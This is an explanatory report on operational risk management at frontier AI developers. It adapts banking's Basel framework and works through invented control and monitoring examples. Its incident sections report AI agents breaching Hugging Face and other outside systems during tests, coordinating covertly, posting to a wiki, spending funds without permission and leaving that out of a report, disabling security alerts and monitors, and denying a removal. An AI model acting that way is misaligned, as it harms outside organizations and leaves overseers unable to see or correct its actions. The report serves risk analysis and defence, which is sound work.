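# Operational risk management and security controls at frontier AI developers

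## What counts as operational risk at a frontier AI developer?

Operational risk is the risk of loss or harm from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The term comes from banking, where it is separate from credit risk (a borrower does not repay) and market risk (assets fall in price). Examples include a clerk entering the wrong amount, a trader hiding his losses, a hacked payment system and a flooded office.

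Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest available capability, face much the same operational risk. They employ people with access to valuable secrets, depend on vendors, ship software to many customers at once and operate computer systems that outsiders want to break into. Their products can also cause harm directly when a procedure around them fails, whereas a financial product such as a mortgage rarely does.

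### The banking definition and where it came from

The standard definition of operational risk comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international rules for banks. Its *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets) defines it as the chance that a bank suffers a loss because its procedures, staff or technology fall short or break down, or because of something that happens outside the bank. The definition includes legal risk, such as fines and settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk.

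Operational risk excludes strategic risk, which covers much of what people argue about in AI. A board that decides to build a more dangerous model because a competitor is building one has made a strategic choice, perhaps a terrible one, but no process has failed. Releasing that model without a test that the company's own rules require would be an operational failure.

Banks have always known about fraud and computer breakdowns, but for a long time they didn't treat them as a separate category of risk. *The Invention of Operational Risk* (Power, 2003) describes operational risk as a residual category, covering whatever was left over after market and credit risk. The case usually cited to explain why it became a category of its own is Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old that collapsed in February 1995. Nick Leeson, who ran its futures subsidiary in Singapore, was authorized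 to make only low-risk trades that exploited price differences between two exchanges, but he took large unauthorized positions for about two and a half years. He controlled both the trading desk and the back office that recorded the trades, so he could hide the losses in secret accounts. The losses reached £827 million, against group capital of roughly £350 million, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), which summarizes the official British inquiry. The inquiry blamed an almost total failure of controls rather than the complexity of the products.

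Power thinks the Committee was already reconsidering its 1988 capital rules when Barings collapsed, and that regulators used the collapse afterwards to give the new category a history. The pressure for change came from banks, which complained that the 1988 rules did not distinguish well between riskier and safer institutions. Once the Committee decided to tie capital more closely to measured risks, it also had to address unmeasured risks, which the old, cruder ratio had arguably covered by accident. Its June 1999 proposals became Basel II, the 2004 agreement that gave operational risk its own capital charge.

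### Seven types of event

The Committee sorts operational losses into seven event types, and a supervisor may ask a bank to map its past losses onto them. The developer events in the right-hand column below are hypothetical.

| Basel event type | What it covers at a bank | A plausible event at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Theft, or deliberate evasion of law or company policy, involving at least one insider | An engineer copies model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and sells them |
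| External fraud | Theft, forgery or hacking by a third party | An intruder uses a stolen employee credential to reach the servers that hold the weights |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment, health or safety law | Contractors who review violent material sue over psychological injury |
| Clients, products and business practices | Negligent or unintentional failure toward clients, or a flaw in a product's design | A faulty release goes out with its misuse filter switched off |
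| Damage to physical assets | Natural disaster, terrorism, vandalism | A fire destroys part of a data center during a training run |
| Business disruption and system failures | Hardware, software or utility outages | A bad update takes the model offline for every customer for a day |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Errors in processing, and failures by vendors and counterparties | A vendor's error leaves a test environment open to the internet |

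Most of the Basel categories in the table carry over easily to AI developers, but two fit badly. Under external fraud, the Basel Committee lists theft of information only where it causes a monetary loss. If someone copies a model's weights, the developer still has the model, and its accounts may show no loss for months. Internal fraud requires an insider who intends to get round the rules. An AI agent that works inside the company and circumvents an access restriction looks a lot like that insider, but the nearest Basel entry is probably "model / system misoperation", an example listed under execution and process management. A developer that adopted the table unchanged would therefore put some of its most serious events in the same category as data-entry mistakes.

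### Operational failure and dangerous capability

An operational failure occurs when one of an organization's processes does not work. A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do serious harm, for instance by finding and exploiting weaknesses in other people's software. A company can have either without the other. Its billing system can crash even if its models are harmless, and it can have a model with formidable hacking skills but prevent harm by keeping that model properly isolated.

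Developers' safety frameworks, which set out which risks call for which safeguards, focus mainly on risks from model capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that they concentrate on listed categories such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberoffense and automated AI research, and do less to establish processes for identifying other risks. A company can follow such a framework carefully and still overlook operational risks, such as a vendor's network settings going unchecked.

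In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that it had been testing models on hacking exercises in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection but did, and that the models broke into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model during a test). The break-ins required both the open connection and a model capable of hacking. The label should be treated with some caution, because a company may find it more comfortable to report a wrong setting than a badly behaved model, and Anthropic itself concedes that the line between the two is not perfectly clear.

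One proposal puts this interaction into a formula. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, scores the damage that a misaligned model *m* could do as a product:

ECAR(*m*) = C(*m*) × A(*m*) × R(*m*)

ECAR, or "effective compute-at-risk", multiplies three terms. C is the computing power used in training, a rough stand-in for capability. A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of downstream systems and users it can affect, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A very capable model in a perfect sandbox therefore scores close to zero. An operational failure like Anthropic's suddenly raises R while C stays the same. To address this, Mehta sets a minimum R for any model above a capability threshold, because reach can grow quickly once somebody connects a model to other systems. The formula is an untested proposal, and nobody has calibrated its factors. Multiplying them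 still seems right as a first approximation, and it implies that the same configuration mistake becomes more serious with each generation of models.

Banking losses can also involve more than one kind of risk. Leeson's losses came from falling share prices in Japan, which is a market risk, but they could grow so large only because no one else could see his positions. The Basel Committee's capital rules treat operational losses related to market risk as operational. By analogy, harm that needed both a capable model and a broken process would count as operational.

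### Controls, near misses and the three lines

A control is a procedure or technical measure that prevents, detects or limits a failure. The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026), a set of guidelines for banks, gives examples that any company could copy, such as separation of duties, two-person approval for sensitive actions, and restricted access to assets and records. It also lists a vacation policy that keeps staff away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks, long enough for a colleague to take over the work and notice irregularities. Equivalent controls at an AI developer might be a rule that no single employee can export model weights, an alarm on unusual data transfers, and a switch that cuts off a test environment.

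Inherent risk is the risk before controls are taken into account, and residual risk is what remains after them. Suppose that 1 test run in 1,000 gives a model an unintended route to the internet, and that a monitor stops 9 out of 10 of those runs before the model touches anything outside the sandbox. Over 100,000 runs, the inherent risk is 100 harmful events and the residual risk is 10. The other 90 are near misses, meaning failures that could have caused harm but did not. Banks often keep near misses in the same database as their losses, which is worthwhile because it gives them more failures to learn from. In this invented example, there are nine times as many near misses as harmful events. These figures hold only if the monitor does not fail in the same runs as the sandbox. If a single misunderstanding between the developer and its vendor disables both, the residual risk is the full 100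 events.

Each of these controls needs an owner and someone else to check it, and the three lines model divides this work. In the version the Basel Committee recommends, the business units form the first line. They identify the risks in their own activities, set up controls and report the risks that the controls do not cover. The second line is a separate risk function, which forms its own view of those risks and challenges the first line's assessments. The third line is independent assurance, usually internal audit, which reviews the other two and reports to the board.

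At a frontier developer, the research and product teams would be the first line, a risk or compliance team the second, and internal auditors the third. Security staff are harder to place because the people who write the security policy often also run the systems. When a unit combines first- and second-line duties, the Committee asks banks to document which duties belong to which line and to stress the second line's independence.

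Barings shows how all three can fail together. Leeson both ran the business and kept its records. Reporting lines were so confused that nobody in London was clearly responsible for supervising him. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, internal audit identified many of the weaknesses that later caused the bank's collapse in August 1994, but management acted too slowly or not at all.

### Three ways to make a firm run its controls

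A control regime is the set of rules and institutions that makes a firm run its controls even when it would rather spend the money elsewhere. Basel II divides this task among three "pillars".

The first is the capital requirement, which makes a firm hold a minimum amount of loss-absorbing funding in proportion to its risk. The requirement is also supposed to give owners a reason to prevent losses, at least where the required amount rises with a poor record.

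Under the second pillar, supervisory review, a public authority keeps examining the firm and can demand changes. Supervisors look at policies, systems and staff, so they can object to a weak control before it leads to a loss.

Disclosure is the third. Larger banks publish ten years of annual operational losses so that investors and trading partners can judge them. Those judgments depend on accurate figures, which audits help ensure. Internal auditors are employees of the firm, but they report to the board and are independent of the teams they examine. External auditors come from an outside body to assess the controls, and a supervisor may also use their work.

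### How a developer differs from a bank

Much of the harm from a developer's failures falls on outsiders, whereas a bank's loss database records the bank's own losses, such as write-downs, legal costs, settlements and repairs. If a contractor pays for a mishap, the Basel Committee does not count the cost as the bank's loss. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) gives the extreme case of a terrorist who builds a biological weapon with the help of an AI system, where society rather than the developer bears the harm. Lawsuits can make the developer pay for some of the harm, but only up to what it can afford. Beyond that point it is judgment-proof, and the threat of further liability no longer deters it.

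*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two international standards. One defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, and the other as the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper gives priority to the second for frontier AI, which is why the definition here adds "harm" to Basel's "loss". Banking differs in degree, since a failing bank can cause other banks to fail, and capital rules exist partly to prevent that.

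Developers also have little loss history. The Basel Committee wants ten years of good loss data before a bank's record is used to calculate its capital charge, and accepts five in exceptional cases. Anthropic began running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 and its earliest incident was in April 2026, so the process that failed was about fourteen months old at the time. Banks had a milder form of this problem around 2000, when they too disputed what to collect and whether the numbers meant anything, but they could at least wait for the data to accumulate.

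Waiting helps less when the technology changes within months. AI Frontiers observes that a new model every few months can make earlier risk calculations obsolete, and Mehta proposes measuring risk over weeks to a few quarters, whereas banking uses cycles of several years. Ziosi and colleagues add that the pace has prevented a stable scientific consensus from forming, so there is less agreement about what a good control looks like. Losses can also build quickly in finance, and a quarter of Barings' eventual losses arose on a single day, but the futures contracts involved did not gain new abilities during that day. An AI developer's product does gain abilities over time, so a control that was adequate for last year's model may be inadequate for this year's even if the control hasn't changed. A company that left a test environment open to the internet in 2023 would probably have suffered no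 harm, but its clean record would have been a poor guide to the harm the same mistake could cause in 2026.

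## What has gone wrong at the developers so far?

Most publicly known operational incidents at frontier developers happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies publish accounts of their own failures, so a rival with few known incidents may have had others it did not disclose.

The public record of incidents is incomplete even for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. On November 16, 2026, California sued the company over cyberattacks by its AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human involvement. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The company had made only 27 of those cases public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). No court has tested the allegations, as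 The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes, and OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major lab has found. That reply has some support, since METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Incident totals are a poor guide to which company is most careful, because a company that looks harder will find more.

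### Faulty releases

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. It praised bad ideas, reinforced anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, the model gave it, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). Users complained within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28 and published a first explanation late on April 29.

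The failure was in OpenAI's decision to release the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the post-mortem OpenAI published on May 2, acknowledges that some of its expert testers had found the model's behavior slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of accuracy. It released the update because the results of its other tests and the reactions of users who tried it were good.

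xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a cruder failure a few weeks later. On May 14, 2025, an unauthorized change to the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok led the bot to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. Users noticed within hours. xAI acknowledged the next day that the change had bypassed its code review.

Three separate infrastructure bugs, the first dating from August 5, 2025, made some of Claude's answers worse. Users complained from early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual ones and did not open a proper investigation until late in the month. In its post-mortem of September 17, the company conceded that its own evaluations had missed the problems users were describing. Its privacy rules had also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the bugs appeared, but letting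 engineers read everything would have weakened the protection those rules give customers.

The evidence for a fourth deployment case is weaker. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that the model deleted users' files and entire business databases without their consent, and that OpenAI had warned of such risks beforehand. If that is right, the company released a model with a known defect and left its customers to guard against it.

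### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented security case is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents in the test were supposed to work alone and mostly without internet access. Instead, they cooperated, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass the test.

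The trouble had started two months before. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on August 26, an agent first sent an improvised message to other agents on May 12, during a training run. By May 26, agents had also found a way onto the internet, and an internal team noticed both behaviors around that time. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

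Late on July 4, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal software service. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the service offline, fixed the vulnerability and told JFrog, the software's maker. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents were back on the internet. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders of the July 5 response did not know about the agents' message board or what it meant. They treated the episode as a compromised server, but the larger problem was that many agents kept looking for ways out.

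OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A new alert on July 19 led OpenAI's security team to investigate the company's own agents, and the team connected them to the breach on July 20. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

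Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, and California claims that the company's security team spent two weeks on repairs, Infobae reports. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents accessed four other services. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters on July 19, but OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

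Outsiders have checked only part of this account. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments had used the message board. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

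The investigation's scope was the bigger limitation. OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates cover the agents' most dramatic behavior but almost none of the managers' decisions. The sightings in May, the June 27 alert and the July 5 repair came earlier, and the discovery came later. The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own account of the management failures and on the untested claims of a state that is suing OpenAI.

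### Other agents outside their limits

Anthropic's own hacking tests led to break-ins at three outside organizations, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026). By September 10 the company had found a fourth case, according to Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026). KPBS reports that Meta has said its systems broke into places they shouldn't have. Meta and Google both had cases in tests that the contractor Irregular ran.

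OpenAI's agents wrote to a website that nobody had asked them to touch. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They published their findings on September 4, 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports. OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026). The direct harm was small, but people outside the company had an interest in knowing that its agents were writing to the open internet.

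Later in September, Australia's government announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access to non-public government information, in a case involving a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data*, reports both this case and a finding by Transluce, an AI research lab, that agents had probed data providers' websites for weaknesses during routine tasks that involved collecting public data. The finding weakens a reassuring view of the Hugging Face breach, that agents attack systems only during hacking tests and developers can therefore concentrate their controls there.

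OpenAI then began to report incidents more regularly. On September 17 it described six more under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). On September 20 an agent escaped its limits during a training run, and on September 25 the company announced a pause in training and testing its most advanced models. California contends that the pause lasted only five days, Infobae reports.

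Three cases from October involve agents working inside OpenAI much as employees do. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. On October 3, another agent was repairing a testing system when it switched off the alerts that go to OpenAI's security team. It took its users' earlier instruction not to send chat messages as permission. A third agent removed a program's monitoring while moving the code, then denied having done so. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates the removal to October 6, but according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI discovered it that day. OpenAI disclosed both monitoring cases on October 20 and said it had no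 satisfying explanation for the behavior. Nobody outside the company is known to have been harmed by them, so they look like near misses. They are still serious because OpenAI relies on such monitoring to notice what an agent does next.

### Intruders and leaks

Outsiders have also broken into developers' systems. Cathedral, a startup founded in 2026 by former employees of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, got into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in less than 12 hours. It was taking part in a bug bounty program, in which a company pays outsiders to look for security holes. According to TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* (2026), Cathedral saw internal chat messages, meeting transcripts and salaries, but not users' conversations with Claude. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral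 reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

Cathedral, a small startup, reportedly breached Anthropic's business systems in 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) traces the entry to third-party software. Anthropic's oversight of its suppliers had failed. Security researchers cited by TRT Haber saw a lapse in basic security rather than a sophisticated attack, but Cathedral used AI agents to find the weaknesses, which may explain how it got in so quickly.

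Diario de Cuyo's *Ciberataque a Anthropic* (2026) adds two cases at OpenAI. In July 2026, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI entered OpenAI's internal systems through flaws in its developer community site and received a reward for reporting them. In October, news emerged that the FBI was investigating an engineer accused of recording confidential OpenAI meetings with a hidden device. If the accusation is true, this is a clear case of internal fraud as the Basel Committee defines it.

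None of these intruders reached a model's weights, but that doesn't show that the weights are safe. Cathedral and Hacktron were looking for vulnerabilities to report, while a thief who copied the weights would have a strong reason to keep the theft secret.

### How long discovery and disclosure took

The table separates the time a failure went unnoticed from the time it stayed private. Where only the combined time is known, the table gives that figure.

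| Case | Event | Who found it, and when | Made public | Event to discovery | Discovery to disclosure | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | April 25, 2025 | Users, by April 28 | April 29 | Up to 3 days | About 1 day | ChatGPT users |
| Grok's instructions (xAI) | May 14, 2025 | Users, the same day | May 15 | Hours | 1 day | Users of X |
| Infrastructure bugs (Anthropic) | From August 5, 2025 | Anthropic, late August, after users' complaints | September 17 | About 3 weeks | About 3 weeks | Claude users |
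| Break-ins during tests (Anthropic) | From April 2026 | Anthropic, by late July | Late July | 3 to 4 months combined, for the earliest | See left | Three organizations |
| Message board and internet access (OpenAI) | From May 12, 2026 | An internal team, late May | August 26 | About 2 weeks | About 3 months | Little known harm at that stage |
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | July 11–13, 2026 | Hugging Face, by July 16; OpenAI, July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI | Up to 5 days; 9 days for OpenAI | 1 day for OpenAI | Hugging Face and users of other services |
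| Wiki posts (OpenAI) | By August 2026 | OpenAI, weeks before the report by outside researchers | September 4 | Unclear | Weeks | The wiki's operators |
| Escape during training (OpenAI) | September 20, 2026 | OpenAI | September 25 | 5 days combined | See left | Unclear |
| Security alerts switched off (OpenAI) | October 3, 2026 | OpenAI | October 20 | 17 days combined | See left | No known outsiders |
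| Monitor removed (OpenAI) | By October 6, 2026 | OpenAI, October 6 | October 20 | Unclear | 14 days | No known outsiders |
| Business systems (Anthropic) | By October 2026 | Anthropic's monitoring and Cathedral, the same day | By October 28 | Hours | Unclear | Anthropic and its staff |
| Service outage (OpenAI) | November 11, 2026 | OpenAI and an outside tracker, within minutes | The same day | Minutes | Minutes | Business customers |

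Companies find a failure quickly when customers notice it. The outage in the last row, which stopped customers from starting new agent tasks for 9 hours and 42 minutes, appeared on OpenAI's status page almost immediately, and an outside tracker registered it within a minute, according to APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage on Nov 11, 2026* (2026). Anthropic's 2025 bugs took weeks to find because they were intermittent. The failures that went unnoticed longest were in test environments, which have no customers. The people harmed by those failures were not involved in the tests and had no reason to connect a break-in with an AI developer.

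Developers disclosed incidents fastest when outsiders already knew about them. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach within one day, but by then Hugging Face had announced the attack and was examining the same evidence. OpenAI kept the May sightings to itself for three months, and the people handling the July response did not know about them during that time either. The two October monitoring cases came out within about two and a half weeks with no known outside pressure, which suggests that the disclosure framework made some difference.

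These lags probably understate the delays across all cases, because the table includes only cases that have been disclosed. If California's figures are right, dozens of OpenAI's cases were still undisclosed in mid-November. The rules don't clearly require developers to report every case. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web observes that thousands of agent posts on a wiki don't fit neatly into either category.

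### Causes that recur across companies

Slow detection, weak control over changes, poorly isolated test environments and dependence on outside suppliers have each caused problems at several developers. The evidence of late escalation comes mostly from OpenAI, but other developers may well have the same problem, since none of them has published such a detailed timeline of a security failure.

Anthropic's open internet connection is the clearest example of a misconfigured environment. OpenAI and California disagree about whether the Hugging Face case is another. The state blames configuration faults in an internal service, according to Infobae, while OpenAI stresses that its agents found previously unknown flaws in JFrog's software. The distinction affects how much blame falls on management, because managers can have settings checked but can't order the repair of a flaw nobody has discovered.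 OpenAI's own report partly supports the state's account. The agents built their first message board with access OpenAI had given them, without exploiting a flaw. OpenAI had also connected many supposedly separate tests to a single shared service, so one weakness in that service undermined the isolation of all of them.

The choice of test tasks made the problem worse. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some tasks may have no known solution. Those 198 are 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up, so when they could not solve a task, they looked for answers elsewhere. OpenAI could have made this less likely without better security engineering, by removing the tasks its models had never solved or giving agents an acceptable way to stop.

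Contractors and suppliers were involved in cases at four companies. Cathedral entered Anthropic through other firms' software, and Irregular ran the tests involved in the Meta and Google cases. OpenAI's agents exploited a JFrog product, although OpenAI hosted that product itself and set its rules. A contractor that runs a test knows how the environment is set up, while the developer knows more about what the model can do. Each may assume that the other has checked whether the model is safe to run in that environment. The risk is greater when several developers hire the same contractor, because one mistake can affect them all.

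Change control means reviewing a change to a running system before it takes effect. xAI had such a procedure, but the change to Grok bypassed it. OpenAI reviewed GPT-4o but gave too little weight to the testers' doubts. At Anthropic, a routine change on August 29, 2025, to how requests were spread across servers made one of the existing bugs much more common, and the company did not connect the change with the complaints that followed. A newer difficulty is that agents now make some of the changes. In the October cases at OpenAI, two agents altered the monitoring itself during ordinary coding jobs. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The review of agents' changes was therefore letting these launches through.

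Detection was slow partly because developers watched their tests less closely than their products. OpenAI admitted after the breach that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS. It also maintains that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. By its own account, the company had a detector that would have worked but did not run it on agents with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's discovery of its role also depended partly on luck, because the alert of July 19 concerned an attack on its own infrastructure, which had contributed nothing to the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face's investigators contacted it. The investigators had already found the address of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

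Late escalation is the cause that better technology would do least to fix. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. In late May, the people who saw the problem could not stop it themselves, and their observation did not reach the leaders of the July response. The June 27 alert did reach staff with the authority to recommend a halt. But a test of hacking ability is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, and Infobae reports that OpenAI explained the alert this way. Such alerts are easy to dismiss unless someone has decided in advance which behavior ends the test. Barings' managers were slow to act even on a much clearer warning.

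## How do developers find failures before they cause harm?

Banks have a fairly standard set of methods for finding weak processes before they cause a loss. Staff assess their own risks, experts work through bad scenarios, and managers watch a few numbers for early signs of trouble. Banks also learn from failures already under way through near-miss reports, post-mortems, live monitoring, rewards for outside hackers and channels for employees to raise concerns. These methods aren't technically difficult, but banks have struggled to use them well. The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021) reports that a 2014 review found several of the Committee's principles, first issued in 2003, poorly implemented.

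OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company publishes to comply with Californian and European rules, is one of the fuller public descriptions of a developer's methods. Its risk assessments concern severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs over $1 billion. As far as anyone knows, the Hugging Face breach was far below both thresholds. OpenAI's incident response plan also covers smaller events, but it applies only after something has gone wrong.

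### Self-assessments and scenarios

In a risk and control self-assessment, the team that runs a process lists what could go wrong and rates the likelihood and impact of each failure. It then lists its controls and rates each failure again with the controls in place. The second line challenges the ratings. The main advantage of asking the people who do the work is that they know which steps their colleagues skip. However, they also have a reason to rate themselves favorably, and they can't list a failure that none of them has imagined.

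Scenario analysis helps a team find failures it has not imagined. A group that includes people from outside the team works through a severe but plausible event, from the first mistake to the final harm, and estimates how often it might happen and how bad it would be. The method suits organizations with little loss history, which includes every frontier developer.

OpenAI does something similar for its models' capabilities. It develops risk scenarios, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and sorts models into tiers. For example, a model in the top tier for hacking can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The tiers cover only capabilities, not test environments, suppliers or releases. OpenAI says it runs models in sandboxes that restrict outbound connections by default, but it gives no estimate of how often that restriction fails.

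Other developers' frameworks have a related gap. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international risk management standards, and found that the frameworks often leave unclear how test results translate into the likelihood and severity of harm. Developers may well do more than they publish. For example, OpenAI is certified under ISO 27001, an information security standard that requires a risk assessment, so it has presumably done at least one for its own systems, but its public framework does not include the results.

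### A worked self-assessment

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a contractor configure 500 environments a year for hacking tests. The developer wants to assess the risk that an agent finds an unintended connection to the live internet and uses it to break into another organization's systems.

The team expects that, without controls, 10 of the 500 environments would have such a connection and agents would exploit it in half of those cases, resulting in five break-ins a year. It rates likelihood at 5 on a five-point scale, where 5 means at least one event a year and 2 means one every 10 to 30 years. It rates impact at 4, for serious harm to an outside organization without loss of life. Multiplying the two ratings gives a score of 20 out of 25.

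The team has two controls. Before each test, an automated check compares the environment's network settings with the contractor's list of permitted addresses and catches nine out of ten faulty environments. During the test, a monitor blocks traffic to any address that isn't on the list and stops nine out of ten agents that try to get out. The expected number of break-ins falls to 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. Likelihood drops to 2, but impact stays at 4 because neither control limits what an agent does after it gets out.

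The risk function then asks what happens if the contractor's list is wrong. Both controls rely on the list, so neither would detect an error in it. If errors in the list cause 2 of the 10 faulty environments, those two produce one break-in a year (2 × 0.5), and the other eight add 0.04. The team therefore has to raise the likelihood rating back to 5.

To fix this, the team changes the check to try connecting to an outside address instead of reading the list. The developer's own security staff also take over the list that the monitor uses. If both controls now work as well on these faults as on the others, the original estimate holds.

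| Stage | Break-ins per year | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 5 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Team's first rating with controls | 0.05 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| After the risk function's challenge | 1.04 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| After the repair | 0.05 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The third row has the same score as the first, even though the controls prevent almost 80 percent of break-ins. A five-point scale is too coarse to show the difference, so it's worth keeping the estimated frequency next to the score.

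The team also needs a key risk indicator, a number that tends to move before serious harm occurs. It decides to count the times the monitor blocks outside traffic from an environment that had passed its check, since counting break-ins would be too late. Each blocked attempt is a near miss and shows that the check missed something. The team estimates that one faulty environment a year passes the check, that an agent tries to use the connection in half of those cases, and that the monitor stops nine out of ten attempts, which gives 0.45 blocked attempts a year. If blocked attempts occur independently, about 11 percent of quarters would have at least one, and fewer than 1 percent would have two or more.

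The team therefore sets two levels. After one blocked attempt, it stops that test and tells the risk function the same day. After a second in the same quarter, it stops all hacking tests until a senior manager outside the team approves a restart. Two blocked attempts could be bad luck, but much more likely the check is worse than the team believed. Setting levels beforehand would have made it harder for OpenAI's on-call staff to let the test continue after the June 27 alert.

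An indicator that stays at zero is reassuring only if the monitor works. The team can test the monitor by planting faulty environments. The monitor would have to catch 29 out of 29 for the team to be 95 percent confident that it catches at least nine out of ten, and that result would apply only to faults that resemble the planted ones. The team should also repeat the whole assessment for each new model, since a more capable agent may exploit an open connection more than half the time.

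### Indicators, near misses and post-mortems

Other useful indicators at a developer might include overdue security fixes, unreviewed alerts and the share of test runs without full monitoring. OpenAI publishes capability thresholds for its models but no thresholds for operational indicators like these. It has a fair reason to keep some of them private, because an intruder who knew the exact threshold for an alarm could stay below it. But the company could report how often it had crossed its thresholds without revealing them.

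Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable for companies to share. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, he points out that an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary never makes the news, but other companies with similar systems need to know about it.

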